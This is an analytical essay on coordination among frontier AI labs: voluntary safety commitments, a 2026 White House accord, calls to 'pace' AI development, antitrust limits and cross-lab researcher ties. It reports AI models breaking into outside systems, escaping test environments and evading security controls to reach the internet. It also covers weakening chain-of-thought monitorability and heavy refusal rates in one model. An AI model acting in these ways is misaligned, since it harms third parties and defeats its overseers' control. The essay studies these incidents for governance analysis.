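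The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent and 11 of the 16 at zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe because the details could help an attacker. But outsiders then can't check whether these companies are keeping their promise, so it does little to reassure rivals.

The seven original signatories averaged about 69 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. I wouldn't attribute this gap to the length of the list, although it is consistent with the case for short lists.

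 The first seven included the best-known labs, which had the most practice at publishing safety reports and the most journalists watching them.

Companies also got some of the credit for things they were doing before they promised anything. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the company promised the White House that it would arrange such tests. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described this problem. The scores show what companies did, but measuring the depth of the commitments would also require knowing what companies would have done without them.

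The Seoul commitments were easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety policy by February 2025. By the end of that year, 12 of the 20 signatories had one, including all six American contenders but not Z.ai or Mistral. Most of the signatories without a policy were smaller or less advanced companies, so the record is better among the developers that matter most for a race.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 policies against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The policies scored between 8 and 35 percent, and one that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52 percent. A low score doesn't mean a company broke its Seoul commitments, which required much less than the 65 criteria. But companies generally didn't specify the capabilities at which they would pause development,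 so an outsider would struggle to tell when the central promise to stop applied.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

By 2026 part of the Seoul promise had become law in California, where large developers must publish a safety policy and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Anthropic had made one of the most demanding voluntary promises, to not train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it replaced this with a more conditional policy, partly because its rivals had made no equivalent promise. OpenAI's policy already allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to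 a rival's release.

### The 2026 accord

The White House accord is short, and most of it describes four layers of controls and audits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through them almost clause by clause:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They also have to stop models from breaking into computer systems.
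2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** Its members receive reports from everybody above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models or how much computing power it may use, which is why Gan expects no slowdown from the accord.

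The clause about break-ins was clearly a response to recent incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Better controls would plausibly have caught some of this, but companies also have to listen to their own staff. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee is the part of the accord best suited to keeping such warnings from being ignored, if its members are willing to overrule executives.

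The value of the outside audits depends on who does them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and needn't publish the findings. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out assessments or what counts as independent. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it is judging, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. The gap she describes is real, though her firm sells these assessments and she would gain from stricter requirements.

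The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published one (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for setting the standards they will use. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the pledges remain voluntary.

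Even so, the timetable makes the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor. An auditor with good access could also be useful later, because verifying a limit on speed or computing power would require somebody inside each lab.

Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had already promised to. The 2023 commitments, for instance, included outside testing. Regular audits, with results reported to an independent board committee, go further and are probably the main change for companies that had neither the audits nor the committee.

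### Few signatories or government pressure?

The two White House commitments have about the same number of signatories, and both are fairly shallow. The Seoul commitments have more than twice as many signatories and a much stronger text. The EU code is the most useful comparison, because six contenders signed it and five signed the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI signed both. In Europe they accepted a regulator and a test for whether to proceed, while in Washington they accepted auditors of their own choosing. The number of contenders can't explain that difference, but the AI Act can, because companies in Europe had to obey it whether or not they signed the code.

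Meta's choices fit the same explanation. It rejected the European code, and a year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, became the main author of the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to the state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the signing, where Zuckerberg talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win over the other guests before and around the lunch. An industry that writes its own commitment tends to choose terms its members can easily accept.

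The small field probably helped with speed. Five contenders and a chip maker went from an idea to signatures in about a week, which is hard to imagine with 20 companies. But small negotiations also exclude people. In August, the government had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies about rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the rules private and that smaller labs objected.

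Government and public pressure explain the pact's timing better than the size of the field does, since the field had been small for years. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the hacking incidents, the midterm elections five weeks away and a September poll. In the poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

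That pressure was enough to get the companies to take part, but the government didn't use it to demand much. On the morning of the signing, President Trump promised never to stifle the technology and described the accord as "morally binding". The text mentions that laws might follow one day, but without a credible threat of legislation, the companies had little reason to fear that something stricter would replace a shallow promise.

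Seven commitments are too few for firm conclusions, especially since the same companies signed most of them. They do show that having few signatories is not enough to produce a demanding promise. None of them limits the speed of AI development, so they can't show whether a government that pushed hard for such a limit would find it easier to bind five contenders than 15.

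## Did having few leading labs make a joint slowdown possible in 2026?

The small number of leading labs helped them call for a slowdown together in 2026, but it didn't lead to an agreement. On 12 September, leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of each other. By early December, the companies had adopted no common limit on speed. The only limit any of them had set for itself was Anthropic's two-week waiting period.

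### Nine hours on 12 September

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He thought this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

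Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He wasn't proposing a halt. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records when the others responded.

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he endorsed | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower progress, and outside evaluators at Anthropic whatever its rivals do | How much slower |
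| 11:00 | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Everything specific |
| 12:30 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower progress, and the same access for evaluators | How much slower, and from when |
| 19:00 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay | The details, including whether Google would admit evaluators |

These companies are four of the six developers probably within six months of the frontier, along with Meta and Moonshot. Altman went further than Musk or Hassabis. He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), and he said OpenAI wouldn't go public that year. Anthropic is also a customer of Musk's company.

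The small field plausibly explains the speed of the response, since four people could answer one another in public without a meeting or a draft. But they were also under pressure for reasons mostly unrelated to their number. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Posting a sentence of support also didn't require anyone to give anything up.

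### From evaluators to treaties

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he thought needn't happen strictly in order. A lab can take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. At Anthropic, this means desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. The evaluators don't slow development themselves, but they could later check whether labs are keeping to a limit on it.

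Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult without government help.

The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three possible agreements, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. They could also set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

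### The lead over China as a budget

Amodei argued that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them.

Simple arithmetic shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American labs are L months ahead and slow to a fraction f of their old pace, while Chinese developers keep up that old pace. The Chinese developers draw level after

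L / (1 − f) months.

With the average gap of seven months, the trailing labs catch up in seven months if the American labs stop, in 14 months if the American labs go at half speed, and in 28 months at three-quarter speed. In every case, the American labs end up seven months behind their original schedule, so a gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, which is longer than the seven-month American lead. The extra time would have to come from slowing Chinese developers or reaching an agreement with them. For American labs to halt completely for a year without being caught, Chinese developers would have to slow to about 58 percent of their current pace. The chip export controls that Amodei wants to keep might help slow them, as might the lack of new American models to copy.

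Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the safety problem is. The existing lead would cover a good part of the time needed if a year of extra research solved most of the problem, but it would hardly matter if the research took ten years.

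### Sincerity and self-interest

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their proposal was just an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to benefit themselves.

The dare is a poor test of sincerity, because a lab may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. In Gan's model, a lab that adopts the common rule by itself almost certainly loses the prize. But Sacks had a point about smaller steps, since a lab can admit evaluators or delay one training run without losing the race, and Anthropic eventually did both.

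Amodei also wants Anthropic to stay ahead because, he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices. For example, job candidates tell its rivals why they chose it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company that is behind can still set an example to some extent. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it can slow down more than it has. He also thinks the example falls far short of what safety requires, so encouraging others to match it does too little good to justify speeding up the race.

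Others doubted the motive for the proposal. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive suggested slowing down. Karpf agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

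The charge of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. Compulsory testing favours large companies. If testing costs $20 million, that is 0.2 percent of spending for a lab that spends $10 billion a year and 20 percent for one that spends $100 million. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier restrains the leaders and leaves followers free to catch up. It would also be odd for a company that only wants protection from competition to request outside evaluators with the right to publish.

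The profit motive probably does more to hinder the plan than to explain why Amodei proposed it. He and Altman run companies whose investors expect rapid growth. Still, when Anthropic took a modest first step by announcing a delay to its next model, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Parekh. Investors may have thought the delay too small to matter, and one day's price movement is weak evidence.

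### When rivals may lawfully agree

Under American competition law, a joint slowdown could be illegal even if it made AI safer. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever their benefits. These "per se" violations include agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that an agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can reply that it also makes the market work better, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefits.

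Joint research normally gets this more lenient treatment. A 1984 law guarantees it, and lets partners that notify the government limit their liability to actual damages rather than triple damages. Courts also generally accept technical standards that rivals write together, if the process is fair and based on technical merit. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its own supporters to vote down a plastic alternative.

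Under these rules, labs could develop safety tests together or share warnings about dangerous behaviour with little legal risk, as long as they did not discuss commercial plans. Promising to improve models more slowly would be much riskier, because it resembles a limit on output or quality. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution-control technology, and they settled without a trial. AI labs would be delaying something they consider dangerous, rather than something that protects the public, but both cases involve rivals agreeing to innovate less.

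The labs' natural antitrust defence is that unrestrained competition is unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants cannot argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is harmful. An industry that believes competition is harmful has to ask Congress for an exemption.

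Having few leading labs makes the antitrust problem worse in one respect. Under the rule of reason, an agreement is more suspect if its members control more of the market. Until December 2024, American antitrust guidelines offered joint research a safe zone if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside it. A slowdown works best if no capable lab remains outside, so the most effective agreement would not have qualified.

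### The subscribers' suit and the waiver

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argued that the public statements of 12 September amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers nationwide as a class. When they filed, no court had accepted the class or ruled on their claims.

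The suit appears to have two weaknesses. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have needed more than similar behaviour by rivals to suggest an agreement. A public proposal followed by public acceptances is more than that, but these acceptances specified no amount, date or penalty. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better models. A detailed and effective slowdown would be much easier to challenge in court than the vague one they sued over.

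Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let labs hold certain safety discussions, which he said officials needn't attend. Altman welcomed federal rules but thought the labs could begin without an exemption or new legislation. Both can be right, because some steps don't require an agreement between labs. OpenAI can admit evaluators or pause its own training whenever it likes, but it would take a serious legal risk if it agreed with Google on how fast both companies may improve their models.

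If the waiver were only a Justice Department promise not to prosecute, customers could still sue, so reliable protection would need an act of Congress. That looked unlikely in September. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. But even the subscribers did not object to the companies asking for one.

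European law has no equivalent waiver. Constantin explains that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it. The Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions, but this doesn't bind the courts. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million over an agreement about technology rather than prices. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A lab with European customers could therefore get a US waiver and still face an EU competition case.

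### What the labs did next

The labs made the most progress on evaluators. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House accord also calls for outside auditors, but it doesn't require that they get the same access. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment, so the right to publish may be limited in practice.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, both times unilaterally. On 18 August, before Amodei's essay, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That month it also said it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. On 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model got around its security controls and gained internet access. According to OpenAI's November statement *Managing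 frontier AI risk*, that pause ended on 1 October and frontier training now runs without live internet access.

A containment failure, not Altman's endorsement of a slowdown eight days earlier, caused the September pause, which ended once OpenAI had changed its controls. The pause shows that a lab can stop for more than a week in the middle of a close race, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the lab would stop because of a promise to its rivals.

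On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

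On the same day, Anthropic adopted its waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to keep a new model from immediately improving its successor, and to give human researchers time to study the new model.

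Lifland's group estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These are median results from a very uncertain model, but the six-week postponement almost certainly matters less than the 14-day wait.

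Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would delay progress by at most 84 days, and by less in practice because older models can keep doing research during each wait. If OpenAI doesn't wait too, the frontier may hardly slow at all.

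All three leaders kept releasing new models through the autumn, and public scores have shown no slowdown so far. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about five points between late October and late November, compared with the two points expected from the 2026 trend. One month is too short to show an acceleration, and the new models were probably well into development before September. A slowdown that began that autumn might not appear in public scores until 2027.

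### Two labs and no common unit

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes safeguards that labs would need before each step up.

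As Reece (2026) notes in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, and Altman about how much smarter than people it should become. A lab could satisfy a limit on one and break a limit on the other, because making every model wait 90 days doesn't cap what models can eventually do, and a cap on capability still lets labs race until they reach it.

The labs would also need a common measure on which to base a limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Outsiders could compare models more easily if every lab reported perplexity on the same hidden texts. But two models with equal perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do after further training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would still leave room for large gains in capability.

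### What a smaller field would have changed

Having fewer American labs would have made some of the bargaining easier, because fewer pairs of labs would have had to agree on terms. Vague answers like those of Musk and Hassabis would also have been harder to ignore, and Meta's absence wouldn't have mattered if Meta were no longer a contender. But the leaders reached agreement in principle without these advantages.

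Anthropic and OpenAI give a rough idea of how a two-lab field would have fared. They share first place, both want to slow down, and each made a detailed proposal on the same day. They still hadn't agreed on what to limit, and neither had made its restraint conditional on the other's in a way that could start an exchange. Having only one serious counterpart was not enough to produce an agreement, though eleven weeks is a short time to negotiate one and fear of the law may have kept them from talking frankly.

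The limit set by China would be the same with two American labs as with five, unless the smaller field had a larger lead. Removing capable Chinese developers would relax that limit, but people who talk about a few elite labs usually have a different change in mind. In September, the White House and China took a small step towards Amodei's third stage by agreeing to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it gives the two governments some practice at sharing unwelcome news.

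Two labs would also need the same legal permission as four, and might find it harder to get. Hawley objected to the power of the companies asking. If there had been only two, each would probably have been more powerful, and it would have been harder to dispel the suspicion that they wanted protection from competitors.

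## Can researchers who know each other across labs coordinate on safety?

Researchers at rival labs can coordinate on the parts of safety that require little from their employers, such as passing on warnings, sharing tests and agreeing publicly on good practice. But they can't make an employer delay a model or spend more on safety, and the employer can cut off their outside contacts at short notice.

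Researchers at different labs get to know each other by changing jobs or writing papers together. A researcher who notices a model cheating on its tests can ask a former colleague at another lab whether theirs does the same. Asking takes little effort and needs no contract. The colleague has a reason to answer honestly, because either of them may later want a favour, a co-author or a job from the other. In a small profession, people also hear about those who mislead others or betray a confidence.

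### What rival engineers tell each other

In the best-known study of such ties, *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at American minimills, which make steel from scrap. He chose the four largest of about 40 producers and six others at random. All ten said they regularly traded private technical knowledge with other firms, sometimes direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free. An eleventh firm, Quanex, didn't trade, but von Hippel had added it because others told him it was unusual.

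The engineers didn't keep exact track of favours, but they expected them to be returned and chose partners who had something to offer. Von Hippel explains when such trading benefits a firm. Suppose each of two firms knows one thing that the other doesn't. Each piece is worth 10 points to a firm if both have it and 14 if only that firm has it. If both share, each gets 20 points. If neither does, each gets 14. A firm that takes without giving gets 24, but only once, so firms that expect to deal with each other again do better by sharing.

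If being the only firm with the knowledge were worth 15 extra points instead of 4, two secretive firms would get 25 each and sharing would no longer be worthwhile. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they normally shared freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again once somebody had won it. AI labs rarely get a quiet period like the one between contracts, since the lead has changed hands about every seven weeks.

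A lab gains little from being the only one to know about a danger, and an accident at a rival could bring public anger and regulation on the whole industry. Von Hippel gives the example of chemical companies warning each other about the hazards of dioxin. His theory therefore predicts that warnings will pass between AI labs more easily than methods for building better models.

### When governments listen to experts

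Experts can also coordinate by giving several governments the same advice. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) calls a network of such experts an epistemic community. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what is in their country's interest, so they ask experts. If experts in different countries agree, their governments may adopt compatible policies.

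Haas also sets limits on this influence. In the same volume, a study of the postwar economic settlement found that expert agreement mattered only on questions outside the main political fights. The speed of AI development is now a central issue in such a fight. The evidence is also narrow. Cross (2013) points out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities consists of single case studies of scientists.

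AI safety researchers fit the definition only partly, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what would prevent it. That may not matter much, since *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the American experts who helped spread the idea of nuclear arms control as several factions with some common ground.

### A norm about readable reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this safeguard is imperfect and could easily disappear. It asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the safeguard and to report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with academics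 and independent evaluators.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang started the project before they joined OpenAI. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Their careers show how a few well-connected people can bring competitors together.

OpenAI's Astra soon tested the norm. Safety researchers think it reasons less in visible text than earlier models, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper that set out the norm, and he has acknowledged that readability is "trending in a negative direction". The paper gave critics a standard to hold OpenAI to, but a company can weigh how a decision affects readability, report it and still go ahead.

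Balesni later sought a firmer arrangement. At OpenAI, he worked on commitments by several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable and discussed them with board members and senior executives, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Even if researchers drafted such a commitment, the companies themselves would have to make it.

### Two labs test each other's models

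In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. This avoided many errors but made the models less useful.

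The exercise let OpenAI and Anthropic check for problems that their own tests might miss. It needed both companies' consent, because each loosened some safeguards so the other could run its tests. That summer, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said that safety testing could continue. The tests covered only released models, so they couldn't have shown either lab how advanced the other's unreleased models were.

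Company leaders have taken on some of the later joint work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis and began before September's calls for a slowdown.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

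On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anybody to slow down yet. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list saved that day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,376 by mid-August (Deseret News, 2026).

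The signers range from recruiters, an account executive and a content producer to Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, though Fudenberg and Koh describe them as computer scientists. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz also noticed that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

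The letter's vague wording helped it attract signers. It mentions a "real risk" of losing control without saying how large the risk is or what would happen. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that this understated the danger. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because fewer people would have signed a blunter text.

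The letter is weaker evidence of independent coordination by researchers than it seems. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported it, as The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* notes.

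The letter does seem to have spread the idea of "pacing." Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the word in this sense, and Amodei used it in the title of his September essay, less than seven weeks after the letter. However, the hacking incidents that summer may have influenced him more than the letter did.

### Where researchers' influence stops

Researchers have more power over their employer than most workers do because they are hard to replace. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse and got him back, according to a Brookings essay. But according to the same essay, a single employee probably couldn't stop a risky release, because executives control the budget. When people resign in protest, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

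Staff can pressure one lab by threatening to join its rival, but that would only move the work elsewhere. To slow the whole frontier, key people at every leading lab would have to jointly refuse to do the work. A shortage of elite researchers would help most here, because a few hundred people could then hold up progress. That leverage should shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

Pay also gives researchers a reason to hesitate. Someone with $10 million in company shares loses $1 million if a delay cuts the company's value by a tenth. A slowdown across all labs may cost them less than a delay at their own lab alone, because no rival gets ahead. Hundreds of Anthropic employees signed the 2026 letter while the company was preparing to sell shares, so owning a stake evidently doesn't stop people from supporting a general request.

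Confidentiality duties restrict what researchers can say to each other. In 2024, current and former lab employees objected in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. Earlier that year, Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI, prepared to lose shares worth 85 percent of his family's net worth rather than promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI stopped requiring that promise in May 2024. California now protects lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but this gives them no right to discuss those risks with a friend at a rival lab.

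### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, saying an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

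The three give different accounts of what happened:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang** says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
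- **Balesni** had been working on the cross-company commitments about readable reasoning. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

They also deny leaking information about Astra to the press. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the details OpenAI has kept private. Both accounts could be partly true, since the three say OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself.

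The effect on cross-lab work may be similar either way. Two of the three had jobs that depended on frequent contact with outsiders, and those relationships are hard to hand over to a successor because they rest on personal trust. Colleagues who don't know what they may share will probably share less than the rules allow. The three were worried enough about this to ask OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety groups.

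### The same ties carry capability methods

Companies have a legitimate reason to watch these conversations. One steel firm that von Hippel studied had a rolling method that earned it an extra $140 a ton, about half the full cost of making a ton of ordinary wire rod at the time. It kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining it to a competitor at a trade meeting.

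Safety methods can make AI models more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a joint paper on training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. They saw it as safety research. The technique later helped turn language models into useful assistants such as ChatGPT, and so helped start the present race.

Keeping models' reasoning readable raises the same difficulty, because researchers trying to work out why a model's reasoning has become harder to follow may have to discuss how their company built and trained it, which rivals would like to know. Sharing a set of problems that reveals hidden reasoning is safer, since a lab can do that without describing its own model. Even so, researchers will pass on some capability methods along with their warnings, which helps keep the leading labs close in capability.

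### A small profession or a connected one?

Informal exchange worked among about 40 minimill producers, which suggests that it doesn't require an industry with few firms. Von Hippel also heard that it was common in aerospace and rare among makers of powdered metals. The value of a secret and the ties between engineers probably matter more than the number of firms.

The size of the profession matters more for reputation than for spreading news. If each researcher knows 50 others, chosen at random, a warning passed on twice reaches about 92 percent of a profession of 1,000. In a profession of 10,000, passing it on once more is enough to reach nearly everyone.

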